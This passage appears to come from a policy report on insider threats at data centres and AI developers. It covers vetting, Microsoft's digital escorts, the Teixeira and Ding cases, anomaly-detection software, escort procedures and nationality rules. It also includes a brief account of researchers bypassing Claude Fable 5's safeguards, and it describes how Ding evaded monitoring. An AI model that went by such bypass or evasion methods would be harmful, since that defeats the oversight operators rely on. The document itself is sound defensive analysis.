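Defenders of vetting can accept almost all of this. They only need it to reduce the danger enough to outweigh its drawbacks, even if it misses some spies.

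Part of the case for screening is that it deters people. The National Research Council thought that the polygraph probably does discourage violations and prompt confessions, even though it is poor at detecting lies. It has this effect because people believe it works. Relying on that belief is risky because managers can share it, and the Council warned that overconfidence in the polygraph could lead agencies to relax their other defences. Employment checks can deter people without relying on a mistaken belief, because a telephone call to a university can expose a forged degree.

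Vetting also keeps out people whom nobody should hire. A proper identity check will stop an applicant who is using a stolen name, as the North Koreans did in the earlier remote-work cases, and a criminal records check lets a site turn away a convicted thief. Without any vetting, an intelligence service could immediately send someone with a false name. People stopped by these checks don't appear in a database of successful spies.

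Continuous vetting is the best answer to the objection that people change after they are hired. The strongest official figures come from an early Army trial of automated record checks on 3,370 soldiers, civilians and contractors. The Office of Management and Budget reported the results in its *Suitability and Security Processes Review* (2014), a review of the whole vetting system that followed the 2013 Washington Navy Yard shooting, in which a contractor's employee with a Secret clearance killed 12 people. About 22% of those checked in the Army trial had developed problems since their last investigation that they hadn't reported. The Army suspended or revoked the clearances of 99 people, or 3%, over serious problems that included heavy debts, drug abuse and domestic violence.

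Those are large numbers for a workforce that had already passed its checks. At the same rate, a site with 50 highly trusted staff would have one or two whose access it ought to suspend. The Defense Department was convinced, and by October 2021 it had enrolled its entire cleared workforce, about 3.6 million people, in some form of continuous vetting.

But the trial counted arrests, debts and similar problems, and its figures don't show how many of the 99 would have betrayed anything. The debt calculation suggests that perhaps none would have. The department's system should have covered Laatsch by then, but no database records that a man has become furious with his government. Continuous vetting is probably better at finding people in trouble than people with bad intentions. That is still useful at a data centre, because an employer who learns that a technician is deep in debt can offer help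 or move him to other work before someone tries to bribe him. Offering help also makes false alarms much less wasteful. It might take 300 conversations to reach one spy, but they would do some good for many of the other 299 people, provided the employer doesn't treat them as accusations.

Imperfect vetting is also worth more at a site where nobody works alone. In the earlier example, each of 50 trusted people had a 1% chance of working for the same attacker. Suppose vetting and rechecking halve that to 0.5%:

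Chance of at least one compromised person = 1 − 0.995⁵⁰ ≈ 22%, down from 39%

Chance of at least two = 1 − 0.995⁵⁰ − (50 × 0.005 × 0.995⁴⁹) ≈ 2.6%, down from 9%

Screening reduces the chance that one bad person is present by less than half, and the chance that two are present, which is enough to defeat a rule requiring a second person, by about 70%. These figures are as rough as the earlier ones, but a site that lets vetted technicians work alone benefits much less from the same checks.

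## Can an escort or monitor recognise harmful work?

An escort often knows less about a repair than the engineer she is watching, because a site with the right expertise would not have called in an outsider. Microsoft relied on such escorts for about a decade to protect some of the Pentagon's computer systems.

### Why Microsoft hired digital escorts

The American investigative newsroom ProPublica revealed the arrangement in July 2025. In the 2010s federal agencies were moving their data from their own servers to commercial clouds. The arrangement arose because the Defense Department required anyone handling its sensitive data to be a US citizen, national or permanent resident, but Microsoft had large engineering teams in China, India and the European Union.

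Indy Crowley, the Microsoft manager who negotiated with officials, told ProPublica that the officials suggested hiring Americans to maintain the federal cloud. Microsoft thought this would cost too much. Crowley called escorts "the path of least resistance". Pradeep Nair, a former vice president who helped develop the idea, said using escorts let the company get to market faster. A former employee who worked on cybersecurity strategy remembered opposing the idea as too risky and being overruled. Crowley didn't recall the discussion.

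Crowley also made the more principled argument that it seems odd to stop foreign engineers repairing software if they write it anyway. He once asked an official whether only US citizens had written the code in another government supplier's product, and the official wasn't sure. But companies normally review and test software before they release it, which gives a colleague time to find a hidden flaw, while a command in a support session takes effect immediately on a system that holds real data. Still, Crowley was right that excluding foreign engineers from maintenance doesn't stop them from adding harmful code to the software itself.

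Microsoft started using escorts around June 2016, when it won approval to hold some of the government's most sensitive unclassified data. For the Defense Department, this included material that directly supports military operations.

### From a ticket in China to a Pentagon server

When a cloud service needed work, an engineer in China filed a ticket to take on the job. An escort in the United States picked up the ticket and met the engineer on Microsoft Teams. The engineer briefly described the task, such as updating a firewall or fixing a bug, and sent the commands. The escort then pasted them into the federal system.

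An escort who enters commands for an engineer can stop a harmful one before it runs, but only if she understands it. An escort in a data hall may see a mistake only after the engineer has made it. Matthew Erickson, a former Microsoft engineer who worked on the system, told ProPublica that if a malicious script were named "fix_servers.sh", escorts "would have no idea", although he thought an engineer could disrupt only a limited range of systems this way.

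The engineers also learned about the systems they repaired, because an escort who withholds passwords still can't hide a system's design from the person fixing it. FDD's *Microsoft Omitted Key Details in DOD Security Filings on China-Related Program* (2025), a brief from a Washington think tank, argues that the escorts served as a proxy channel that exposed details of the Pentagon's cloud architecture to people in China. Congresswoman Elise Stefanik's *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–8* (2025), a proposed ban, listed system configurations, network layouts and security controls among the information that foreign staff should not receive.

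### Eighteen dollars an hour

In January 2025 the staffing company Insight Global advertised for an escort. The main requirement was a Secret clearance, and the advertisement described specific technical skills as "nice to have". ProPublica reported that the job paid $18 to $28 an hour. Many of the escorts had recently left the military and still held their clearances.

An anonymous escort at Insight Global said its team of about 50 handled hundreds of interactions a month with Microsoft's engineers in China. The escort said the team had to trust that the engineers' work wasn't malicious, "but we really can't tell". Training could not solve this because the tasks varied too much. Insight Global replied that it assesses candidates' technical abilities at interview and trains the people it hires. Outsiders can't check either account, but the advertisement is more consistent with the escort's.

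Erickson said the escorts were there mainly to stop engineers from seeing passwords and customers' data. Someone with modest technical skills can do that, much as an escort can keep a plumber away from the racks. Microsoft had hired people for this job, which is easier than judging whether a firewall change is safe. That judgment takes more technical skill, as does supervising an engineer who opens a server.

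Paying escorts more would have helped only up to a point, because hiring people who could judge a cloud engineer's commands would have used up much of the saving that led Microsoft to use escorts.

### What Microsoft told the Defense Department

Microsoft said that it had disclosed the escorts and that the government had approved them. ProPublica later obtained the security plan, dated 28 February 2025, that the company sent to the Pentagon's IT agency. The 125-page plan describes "Escorted Access" in several paragraphs about two-thirds of the way through. Microsoft wrote that when "non-screened personnel" asked for access to its government cloud, a screened operator would escort them.

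Microsoft disclosed that it used escorts, but not that the people they supervised included foreigners working abroad or that some escorts worked for staffing companies. The plan did not mention China. An official could easily have read "non-screened personnel" as new American employees whose background checks weren't finished.

The IT agency accepted the plan, and its officials could have asked who these people were. John Sherman, the Defense Department's chief information officer under President Biden, said the right question would have exposed the practice. A former contractor, Tom Schiller, also complained to a department hotline in 2024. The agency's inspector general interviewed him, closed the case that August and referred the matter to management. When ProPublica began asking questions in 2025, a spokesman for the agency couldn't find anyone who had heard of digital escorts.

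Microsoft also hired and paid an outside assessor, Kratos, to check its compliance, as the federal system allows. Microsoft said it had demonstrated the escort process to Kratos but not directly to federal officials. Kratos denied that payment influenced its findings, and did not answer when ProPublica asked whether its assessors knew that unscreened staff could be foreign. FDD wants the government to choose the auditors and security plans to list the location, nationality and employer of everyone with access. Listing those details would be cheap and would have revealed this arrangement in the security plan.

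### The ban and the investigation

ProPublica published its story on a Tuesday. The government reacted within days, and by Friday Microsoft had stopped using engineers in China for the Defense Department's cloud. Microsoft had used a similar arrangement for parts of the Justice, Treasury and Commerce departments, and suggested that it would stop using engineers in China there too. Google said that it had no digital escorts and supported its sensitive government systems with staff who met the citizenship and clearance requirements. If that is accurate, the alternative that Microsoft rejected was feasible, though Google didn't say what it cost.

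In August 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth sent Microsoft a formal letter of concern, which ProPublica describes as less serious than a notice that could lead to the end of a contract. He also ordered an outside audit of the escort programme. According to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon terminates use of China-based engineers to support cloud systems*, the audit was to include the code that Chinese nationals had submitted. A separate investigation would examine whether the engineers had harmed the department's systems.

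The department changed its rules in September. ProPublica reports that cloud suppliers may no longer use staff from adversarial countries on its systems. Engineers from other foreign countries can still work under escort, but the escort "must be technically qualified" in the system concerned. Suppliers must also log the identities of the escort and the engineer, the engineer's country of origin, the commands used and any settings changed.

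President Trump signed a statutory ban in December 2025, which the law firm Greenberg Traurig lists as section 1692 of the defence policy law. ProPublica's *Trump Signs Defense Bill Prohibiting China-Based Engineers in Pentagon IT Work* names China, Russia, Iran and North Korea as the countries it covers. Accounts differ on whether the ban depends on citizenship or location, and Nextgov's *Defense authorization bill includes billions for cyber, intelligence matters* (2025) describes it as covering people physically located in certain countries. GovWin IQ's *Cloud Computing Provisions in the FY 2026 NDAA* (2025), a market analysis written just before the signing, explains that the ban covers indirect access and applies even if a US citizen supervises the work, so having an escort does not exempt an engineer from it.

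The Pentagon had to brief Congress on the changes by 1 June 2026, but no findings from the audit or the investigation appear to be public. The Pentagon told ProPublica it couldn't comment on whether the investigation had found anything.

### Microsoft's defence

Nobody has publicly shown that an engineer used an escort to steal data or sabotage a system. Harry Coker, a former CIA and NSA executive, wondered whether the arrangement might explain some past breaches, but he offered no evidence. Chinese hackers stole about 60,000 State Department emails through Microsoft's systems in 2023, but the federal board's report on the breach didn't mention digital escorts.

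Microsoft says that its foreign engineers had no direct access to customers' data or systems, and that it trained the escorts. It told Fox News that everyone with privileged access had to pass federally approved background checks. It also used automated code reviews and a process called Lockbox, in which an employee in the United States considered whether a request was safe. Nair added that audit logs could alert Microsoft or the government to problems, and he considered the remaining risk minimal.

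These other safeguards are the strongest part of Microsoft's defence, because they mean it wasn't relying on the escort alone. But the company declined to explain how Lockbox worked, so outsiders can't tell whether the reviewer saw the actual commands or only a description of the job. The background checks covered the escorts, but the risk came from the engineers. The lack of a known attack is also weak evidence, because the department apparently didn't know about the foreign engineers and so had little reason to look for an attack. The anonymous escort thought someone would eventually catch a malicious change, but had "no idea" whether that would happen before the change did damage.

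### What Jack Teixeira's supervisors saw

A supervisor doesn't always need technical knowledge to recognise a problem. Jack Teixeira, a cleared technician who maintained computer networks for an Air National Guard intelligence wing on Cape Cod, began sharing secret documents in 2022 with people he knew on Discord, a chat service. His colleagues saw him doing things his job didn't require, and they needed no special expertise to recognise that as a problem.

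Teixeira's job was to keep a Top Secret network running, which didn't require him to read the intelligence on it. In September 2022 colleagues saw him taking notes on intelligence, and his superiors told him to stop. In October, after he asked detailed questions at a briefing, they ordered him to stop digging into material unrelated to his work. At the end of January 2023 someone saw him reading intelligence again. His superiors recorded these incidents in memos, which prosecutors later filed in court. He kept his access until the FBI arrested him in April.

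The Air Force inspector general reported on the case in December 2023. When a colleague confronted Teixeira about a handwritten note, nobody checked what was on it or made sure that he shredded it. Several people knew about individual incidents. A smaller group knew more and deliberately withheld the details from security officials, in some cases because they feared the officials would overreact. The inspector general concluded that if anyone in this group had reported everything they knew, officials would probably have restricted Teixeira's access and the leaks would have ended several months earlier.

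The half-measures may also have made Teixeira more careful. According to the FBI's affidavit, one of his online contacts said Teixeira worried that colleagues would catch him typing out documents at work, so he took them home and photographed them instead.

The inspector general also criticised how the unit ran its night shift. A crew of three watched the heating and air conditioning and answered the phones. Its members sometimes spent hours alone doing maintenance inspections elsewhere in the building, and nobody monitored what they printed. The unit had also encouraged its IT staff to attend intelligence briefings so they would understand why their work mattered. This made it harder for colleagues to say what Teixeira did not need to know.

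The Air Force disciplined 15 people, and a federal judge sentenced Teixeira to 15 years in prison. The pattern is easier to see in hindsight, because many young technicians are probably too curious about what is on the network and few of them leak it. A supervisor who expects a report to end somebody's career has a reason to handle the matter quietly. Sites could make reporting easier by responding to a first report with a small, reversible step, such as suspending access to the sensitive system for a week while someone checks the logs.

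### Linwei Ding's badge

Google had good records of what its engineer Linwei Ding did, but for a long time nobody recognised what the records meant. Ding worked on software for Google's AI supercomputers. In January 2026, a jury convicted him on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets.

According to prosecutors, Ding began uploading confidential files to a personal cloud account in May 2022 and continued for about a year. He copied text from Google's documents into the Notes application on his company laptop, then converted the notes to PDF files and uploaded them. Google's software monitored transfers out of its network, but prosecutors said his method helped him avoid immediate detection. He was an engineer opening documents about his own field, so the access itself would have looked ordinary.

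Ding also took a senior role at one Chinese start-up and founded another. While Ding was in China in late 2023, a colleague scanned his badge at the entrance to his office in California, so the badge record made it look as if he was at work.

Google noticed a new batch of uploads that December. Ding told its investigator that he had saved the files as evidence of his own work, and signed a statement that he had deleted them. He didn't mention the earlier uploads. Later that month Google learned that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of his own company. It then cut off his access, searched his network history and found the uploads from 2022. Security camera footage showed the colleague with Ding's badge.

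The logs were very useful once Google had a reason to read them, about 19 months after Ding's first upload. By then he had taken more than 1,000 files. Someone copying terabytes of model weights might trigger an alarm sooner, but network logs wouldn't show a technician photographing a cluster's wiring diagrams.

The badge trick would have been easy to detect by comparing door records with login records. If someone scans a badge at an office in California while its owner logs in from China, one of the records is misleading. Sites could check maintenance staff the same way, by comparing door records with camera footage and work orders.

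### Software that looks for insiders

Automated detection tries to find such patterns before anyone has a suspicion. A typical system counts what each person does in a day, such as logins, files opened and emails sent, and learns what is normal for that person or for people in similar jobs. It then scores how unusual each new day is. One simple score is:

Score = (today's count − usual average) ÷ usual standard deviation

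The standard deviation measures how much the count normally varies. If a technician usually copies ten files a day with a standard deviation of five, copying 40 gives a score of 6, which is very unusual, while copying 14 gives an unremarkable 0.8. If Ding spread his 1,000 files evenly over a year, that is about four per working day, so a system that counted only files could have missed him.

Researchers have little real data because employers rarely share records of their staff's activity and known insider cases are rare. Most published studies use the CERT datasets from Carnegie Mellon University, which simulate the computer records of an imaginary company.

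| Dataset | Whose activity it records | Harmful activity |
|---|---|---|
| CERT, release 4.2 | 1,000 simulated employees over about 17 months | 70 simulated insiders |
| CERT, release 6.2 | 4,000 simulated employees over about 17 months | Five simulated insiders |
| TWOS, from a university in Singapore | 24 students in a five-day competition | Players who impersonated or betrayed one another |
| Los Alamos National Laboratory | About 12,000 real users over 58 days | Security testers using compromised accounts |

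In 2020 Duc Le, Nur Zincir-Heywood and Malcolm Heywood reported that their system detected up to 85% of the malicious insiders in the CERT data, with a false-alarm rate of 0.78%. In 2017 Aaron Tuor and colleagues used the CERT data to test a system that learned without any examples of insiders. It rated harmful events, on average, as more unusual than about 95.5% of all events. This narrows the search considerably, but an analyst who had to go that far down a daily ranking of 4,000 employees would have to check about 180 people a day.

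A false-alarm rate also means little unless we know how often the system makes a decision. Suppose a site has 500 maintenance staff and its system wrongly flags 0.78% of them each time it runs. If it runs once a month, it produces about four false alarms each time, which a small team can investigate properly. If it runs every day, it produces about four a day, or more than 1,400 a year. In either case, as with polygraph screening, nearly all the alarms would be false.

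The same accuracy may not hold in a real workplace. The designers of a simulation decide how its employees behave and can include only the kinds of variation they think of. Joshua Glasser and Brian Lindauer, who described how the CERT team generated its data, acknowledged that synthetic data is realistic only in the respects its designers planned for. Real people change jobs, cover for sick colleagues and switch to new software, and any of these can look suspicious.

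The attacks are simulated too, and Release 4.2 has three kinds of insider. One starts working after hours, uses a removable drive for the first time and uploads data to WikiLeaks. Another browses job websites and copies files to a thumb drive before leaving. The third is an angry administrator who installs software to capture his supervisor's password. None of them behaves like Teixeira, who read documents on a network he was employed to maintain.

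Warning signs such as night work and the use of removable drives are particularly poor for maintenance staff, because server technicians often work at night to fix faults and many carry removable drives as part of the job. A system trained on office workers would flag them constantly. If it were instead trained to treat such behaviour as normal for technicians, it could easily miss a dishonest one.

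A real company's records are also difficult to label correctly because they may include a thief nobody has discovered. A system that learns from those records may treat theft as normal. Simulations avoid this problem because researchers know exactly who the insiders are.

Ted Senator and colleagues ran a more realistic test in 2013. They used the monitored computer activity of about 5,500 people at a real company, to which a separate team added traces of harmful behaviour that the researchers hadn't designed. The employees were real, but the insiders were still people acting out a plan. A detector that does well in such a test is worth trying, but a site shouldn't use its measured accuracy to decide how many other precautions to drop.

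For maintenance, simple rules may work better than looking for unusual people. A site can raise an alarm whenever someone opens a rack without a work order, a drive disappears from an inventory or a server restarts with unfamiliar firmware. Somebody should be able to explain each of these events within minutes. Such rules miss hostile acts during an authorised repair, so they don't replace the escort.

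### What makes an escort useful

An escort needs enough technical skill to know what the job should involve. The Pentagon's September 2025 rule reflects this but does not specify how a supplier should prove that an escort is qualified. A practical test would be to show the escort a proposed repair and ask which steps could expose data or cause an outage.

However, even experts miss well-hidden sabotage. In 2024, someone using the name Jia Tan added a backdoor to XZ Utils, an open-source project whose trust they had spent about two years earning. Some versions of Linux already included the backdoor when Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found it while investigating why some logins were taking half a second too long. Experienced programmers had missed it even though they could examine the code at leisure, so no site should expect an escort to evaluate an unfamiliar script while the engineer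 they are escorting waits.

A pre-approved procedure makes her task much easier. Instead of deciding whether a command is harmful, she checks whether it matches one that a qualified colleague has already reviewed and tested on a copy of the system. For software, a computer can do the comparison with a hash function, which turns any file into a short fingerprint:

Run the file only if hash(file received) = hash(file approved)

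If the engineer has changed even one character of "fix_servers.sh", the fingerprints won't match and the system won't run it. The same idea works less precisely for hardware. When the accelerator board fails, the approved procedure can specify the part number, the firmware, the tools and the order of the steps. An escort who doesn't know how to fix the board can still notice that the engineer has plugged in a cable that isn't on the list.

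This protection is only as good as the original review. Some faults won't fit any existing procedure, and the engineer should then propose new steps and wait while another expert reviews them. That could keep an expensive machine idle for hours, so managers will want an exception. They can reduce the pressure by keeping spare servers and preparing procedures for common faults.

An escort also needs the authority to stop the work. Microsoft's escorts could end a session and file a report if they suspected something, but a contractor on $18 an hour may hesitate to halt a repair on a Pentagon system because a command looks odd. The site should let escorts stop the work without proof that anything is wrong, and shouldn't count the delay against them. It also needs a plan for stopping safely, since leaving a coolant pipe half connected could do more damage than letting the engineer finish.

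Escorts and monitors find it hard to stay attentive when almost every visit is harmless. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, volunteers searched cluttered pictures for a particular kind of object. They missed 7% of the objects when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. Airports deal with this partly by inserting fake images of weapons into the X-ray screener's display. A data centre could ask some engineers to attempt a harmless deviation from the procedure, to test whether the escort notices.

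Finally, someone other than the escort should review a record of the work. If reviewers examine a random share q of all sessions, recognise harmful work with probability r, and an insider carries out n harmful sessions, then:

Chance of catching at least one = 1 − (1 − q × r)ⁿ

If reviewers check 10% of sessions and recognise harmful work half the time, they have a 5% chance of catching someone who acts once and a 40% chance of catching someone who acts ten times. At the large cluster described earlier, which has 18 hands-on repairs a day, they would review about two repairs daily. Random checks are therefore practical and fairly good at catching someone who steals over many sessions, but poor at catching a single act of sabotage. A site should review every session in which someone installs firmware or changes the cooling controls, and do so before the affected machines go back into service.

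## Should nationality decide who gets access?

A site could reduce the number of people it has to watch by refusing to admit foreigners. The Pentagon has done some of this since it learned about the engineers in China working through digital escorts. Nationality is an attractive test because a guard can check it in seconds, while nobody can check loyalty. But it may not keep out the right people, and American laws already define who counts as foreign in several ways.

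### What American rules require

Security clearances have the strictest nationality rule. Executive Order 12968, from 1995, reserves them for US citizens, though dual citizens can qualify. A non-citizen can get only a limited access authorisation, and only if a specific contract urgently needs their unusual skills and no suitable citizen is available. The authorisation can't cover Top Secret information or anything the United States wouldn't release to the person's own country. Investigators must also be able to check the person's last ten years. A Taiwanese engineer who alone understood a certain machine might conceivably qualify, but approval would probably take too long for an urgent repair.

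The Defense Department is less strict about sensitive unclassified data in commercial clouds and lets permanent residents handle it too. If the data is Secret, the clearance rule applies and permanent residents can't work on it.

Export controls restrict who may learn about a technology. As Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country, known as a deemed export. A foreign person is broadly anyone who isn't a citizen, a permanent resident or a protected refugee. If a chip designer in California shows a controlled circuit diagram to an Indian colleague on a work visa, the law treats this as an export to India, and she may need a licence first.

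Most maintenance falls outside this rule, because the Commerce Department stated in 2016 that potential access to technology isn't a release. A foreign electrician who works beside the racks or a foreign technician who replaces an encrypted drive learns nothing about the model. The rule applies much more clearly to an administrator who can open the weight files. However, the Trump administration dropped a January 2025 rule that would have put some model weights on the control list, so in early June 2026 a developer could usually let a foreign administrator handle weights without a licence.

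### The June 2026 licence requirement

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards, to selected partners. At 5:21 pm on 12 June, it received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring a licence for access by any foreign person. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Amazon researchers had bypassed some of Fable's safeguards and used it to find software flaws, though Anthropic maintains that weaker models could find the same flaws. The company couldn't reliably check its users' nationality, so it turned both models off for everyone, including its own foreign employees.

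A data-centre operator could obey such an order more precisely, because it knows who its employees are. But it would have to work out quickly whom to send home, and it might have to run the night shift without some of its technicians. The letter applied to foreign persons, a term that excludes permanent residents. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) referred to foreign nationals, a term most readers would take to include permanent residents.

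The legal basis was contested from the start. The department relied partly on a power to set interim controls on emerging technologies and partly on a rule about military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls it unprecedented to use those grounds for a worldwide requirement covering every foreign person. According to Harvard Law Review, using a model over the internet probably does not count as a release, since the user never sees the weights, but access to the weights themselves probably does. The department would therefore have had a stronger legal argument for restricting a few foreign administrators than for restricting millions of users.

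On 26 June a second letter exempted certain trusted organisations and their foreign employees, along with Anthropic's own foreign staff, from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. In two weeks, the government had moved from restricting Mythos users by nationality to granting access based on their employer. Mythos was the version with fewer safeguards, but the restrictions on Fable stayed until the department lifted all the controls on 30 June.

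The department reserved the right to impose similar controls again if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments, according to The AZB's *Anthropic Export Controls*. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told Congress that the original letter hadn't gone through an interagency review and hadn't needed one. S&P Global (2026) reports that he also said companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of models. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, but the controls ended a week later, which may have left the court with nothing to block. In October, Conner noted in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) that the administration still hadn't published its framework for frontier models, so outsiders couldn't tell which models it covered.

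### The case for exclusion

The best argument for excluding non-Americans is that some governments can force even an honest person to betray an employer. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires citizens and organisations to cooperate with the state's intelligence work. Lawyers disagree about how far this duty applies to citizens abroad, but a technician who refused a demand couldn't expect a Chinese court to protect him.

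A government can also put pressure on relatives. In 2023 a Brooklyn jury convicted three men over a Chinese campaign to make a former official return from New Jersey. The organisers had brought his elderly father from China to deliver the threat. A state willing to do this to recover a fugitive might also do it to obtain the weights of a leading model.

An applicant's history abroad is also hard to check. To find out whether a Chinese applicant has a criminal record, an employer normally asks him for a certificate from the Chinese authorities. If he is spying for China, that certificate comes from the government he works for. American investigators also can't go to Shanghai to interview his former neighbours.

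Finally, a foreign insider may find it easier to escape punishment. Courthouse News' *Man Accused of Helping Saudi Arabia Spy on Twitter Critics* describes Ali Alzabarah, a Saudi citizen who helped keep Twitter running as a site reliability engineer. Prosecutors say he opened the private data of more than 6,000 users. He left for Saudi Arabia when managers confronted him in December 2015, and prosecutors say he kept working for its government there. Edward Snowden, an American, also fled, but fleeing is easier for someone who already has a home and family in the country he is helping.

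These arguments apply most strongly to citizens of a few hostile states and much less to Canadians. They also apply to some Americans. A naturalised American whose parents live in Shanghai faces the same threat as her Chinese colleague, but a citizenship rule would admit her.

### The case for judging individuals

The Twitter case also shows that a state can recruit someone who isn't its citizen. Alzabarah's co-defendant, Ahmad Abouammo, was a dual US and Lebanese citizen, so a rule against Saudi citizens wouldn't have affected him. Prosecutors alleged that a Saudi adviser gave Abouammo at least $300,000 and a $20,000 watch, and in August 2022 a jury convicted him on six of 11 counts, including acting as an unregistered foreign agent (Axios' *Former Twitter employee convicted of spying for Saudi Arabia* (2022)).

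Nathan Laatsch and Jack Teixeira were also citizens, as their Top Secret clearances required. Such cases can't show which group is more dangerous, and neither can Herbig's database, because she set out to study Americans. A 2021 count by Alex Nowrasteh of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, is more useful. He found about 1,500 people involved in espionage and related crimes in the United States between 1990 and 2019. About 60% were born abroad, though immigrants were only about an eighth of the population. But his count includes crimes such as illegal exports, and many people born abroad are now citizens whom a nationality rule would let in. Such a rule also wouldn't have excluded the 40% born in America.

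A developer that excludes foreigners could also lose many of its best people. Khawam and Schnabel cite an estimate that roughly 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were foreign-born or foreign-educated. They also cite a survey of leading AI conferences in 2024, in which 38% of researchers had done their first degree in China. Some of these people are now American citizens, so a foreign-person rule would exclude fewer of them than the percentages suggest.

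Some people who leave after being denied access might help a rival. Qian Xuesen, a Chinese rocket scientist at the California Institute of Technology, lost his clearance in 1950 over alleged communist ties. He left for China in 1955 and led the development of its missiles. The Federation of American Scientists similarly warns that exclusion from research grants can push people and ideas towards hostile states.

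This argument is much weaker for maintenance staff, because a rival gains little from hiring a chiller engineer whom an American site turned away. The argument matters more for the manufacturers' specialists, some of whom are the only people on the continent who can repair a particular machine.

Khawam and Schnabel want developers to adopt technology control plans, the written procedures that defence and chip companies use to manage foreign employees' access. Most employees would need only a check of their immigration status and a search of official lists. People who could move raw weights would face something closer to a clearance investigation. For employees in between, Khawam and Schnabel borrow from the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, the American export rules for weapons, which allow certain transfers to employees of other nationalities after a check for "substantive contacts"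 with listed countries, such as regular travel, business ties or continuing contact with government agents.

Employers would struggle to do the deeper checks alone. Under a California law, a company that hires an outside investigator to report on an applicant must tell the applicant what the inquiry covers and let them request a copy of the report. One expert told the Senate that this can prevent checks for foreign influence, because nobody wants to show the evidence to a suspected spy. Khawam and Schnabel suggest that the government could hold the sensitive information itself and send the developer only a recommendation, as part of the vetting help offered in the 2026 memorandum. Some Chinese employees would still need individual export licences, and would have to stay away from the controlled work while they waited for them.

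### When vetting beats exclusion

A rough calculation with invented figures shows what the choice depends on. Suppose a site has 200 maintenance staff, including 30 foreign persons. Each foreign person has a 1% chance of being compromised, and everyone else has a 0.2% chance. The expected number of compromised staff is:

(30 × 0.01) + (170 × 0.002) = 0.64

If the site excludes the 30, it has to replace them with people who carry the ordinary risk. Suppose that vetting someone, rather than excluding them, halves the risk, provided investigators can check their history.

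| Policy | Expected number of compromised staff |
|---|---|
| No exclusion and no vetting | 0.64 |
| Vet everyone, but learn nothing useful about foreign staff | 0.47 |
| Exclude foreign persons, vet nobody | 0.40 |
| Vet everyone, with good foreign records | 0.32 |
| Exclude foreign persons and vet everyone else | 0.20 |

Vetting works better than exclusion if investigators can check foreign histories, but worse if they can't, so the difficulty of checking foreign records is probably the most important argument for exclusion. Doing both gives the lowest figure in the table, but the site loses 30 trained people. The table doesn't account for how a hostile service would adapt. If it couldn't place its own citizens, it would probably try harder to recruit Americans.

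A better rule might base access on how much of a person's past investigators can check, regardless of citizenship. Britain comes close to this. It normally expects five years' UK residence for Security Check and ten for Developed Vetting, and it doesn't generally require citizenship for vetting, although it reserves some posts for British citizens. Under such a rule, an American site could admit a foreign technician who had spent the last decade in Norway, if the Norwegian authorities cooperated, but might turn away an American who had spent that decade in Moscow.

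### The recorder at OpenAI

Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old OpenAI engineer, is accused of hiding a recorder in a conference room. According to National Herald's *US charges OpenAI engineer over alleged attempt to record confidential meetings*, company staff found the device on 30 September 2026, wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into a USB port behind the television. Prosecutors say Alfozan wasn't authorised to enter the room, and that on 5 October cameras recorded him going in and checking behind the television. Security staff found a similar device that day in a bag he had left unattended. Federal agents arrested him on 9 October, and OpenAI dismissed him.

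He pleaded not guilty on 6 November to intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison. Prosecutors haven't charged him with espionage, and in mid-November they told the court they were "not aware of any" evidence that he had spied, stolen trade secrets or acted for a foreign government. At a hearing on 24 November, they said investigators had found 540 recordings on one of his devices, dozens of them of OpenAI meetings, and trade-secret material on his computer. The judge, who had refused bail in October, released him on a $1 million bond, according to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*. His lawyer expects most or all of the government's concerns to "prove illusory". The trial is due to start on 20 January 2027, but the defence plans to ask for a delay.

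Mint, citing the Justice Department, describes Alfozan as a Saudi citizen and a lawful permanent resident of the United States. As a permanent resident, he isn't a foreign person under the export rules, so the June letter wouldn't have applied to him. The table compares him with three people from earlier cases. The US Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft* identifies one of them, the Google engineer Linwei Ding, as a Chinese national, but public accounts don't make clear whether he was a permanent resident.

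| Person | Citizens only | Citizens and permanent residents only | No citizens of China, Russia, Iran or North Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abdulrahman Alfozan (charged, denies it) | Excluded | Admitted | Admitted |
| Ahmad Abouammo | Admitted | Admitted | Admitted |
| Nathan Laatsch | Admitted | Admitted | Admitted |
| Linwei Ding | Excluded | Depends on his status | Excluded |

Only a rule limiting access to citizens would have kept Alfozan out, and it would also exclude every other permanent resident. The arms rule's list of countries wouldn't have helped, because Saudi Arabia isn't on it. Individual vetting might have raised questions about him. Prosecutors say he was often in touch with people connected to the Saudi government (Engadget's *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government*), and The Indian Express reports that a Saudi royal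 tried to recruit him for a new AI venture. An employer that required staff to report foreign contacts would have had a reason to ask about these, if he had reported them. None of these contacts is illegal, and technology companies often try to hire one another's engineers.

A lock that opened the conference room only for people with a meeting there might have stopped whoever planted the recorder, regardless of their nationality.

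### When an employer may insist on citizenship

A private developer can't simply choose the citizens-only rule. A 1986 law, 8 U.S.C. § 1324b, bars employers with at least four employees from rejecting applicants or dismissing staff because of their citizenship status. It protects citizens, US nationals (mostly people born in American Samoa), refugees, people with asylum and most permanent residents, though permanent residents lose this protection if they don't apply for citizenship within six months of becoming eligible. It doesn't protect people on temporary work visas from this kind of discrimination.

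An exception applies where a law, regulation, executive order or government contract requires a particular citizenship status. A cloud provider can therefore require citizenship for a job that needs a clearance, but it must accept permanent residents on a Defense Department contract that accepts them. A provider running a commercial data centre that holds unclassified model weights ordinarily has no such requirement to rely on.

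The exception covers government contracts but not private ones, which matters when several companies share a site. If a developer's contract required a manufacturer to send only citizens, the manufacturer couldn't use that contract to justify refusing to hire a permanent resident.

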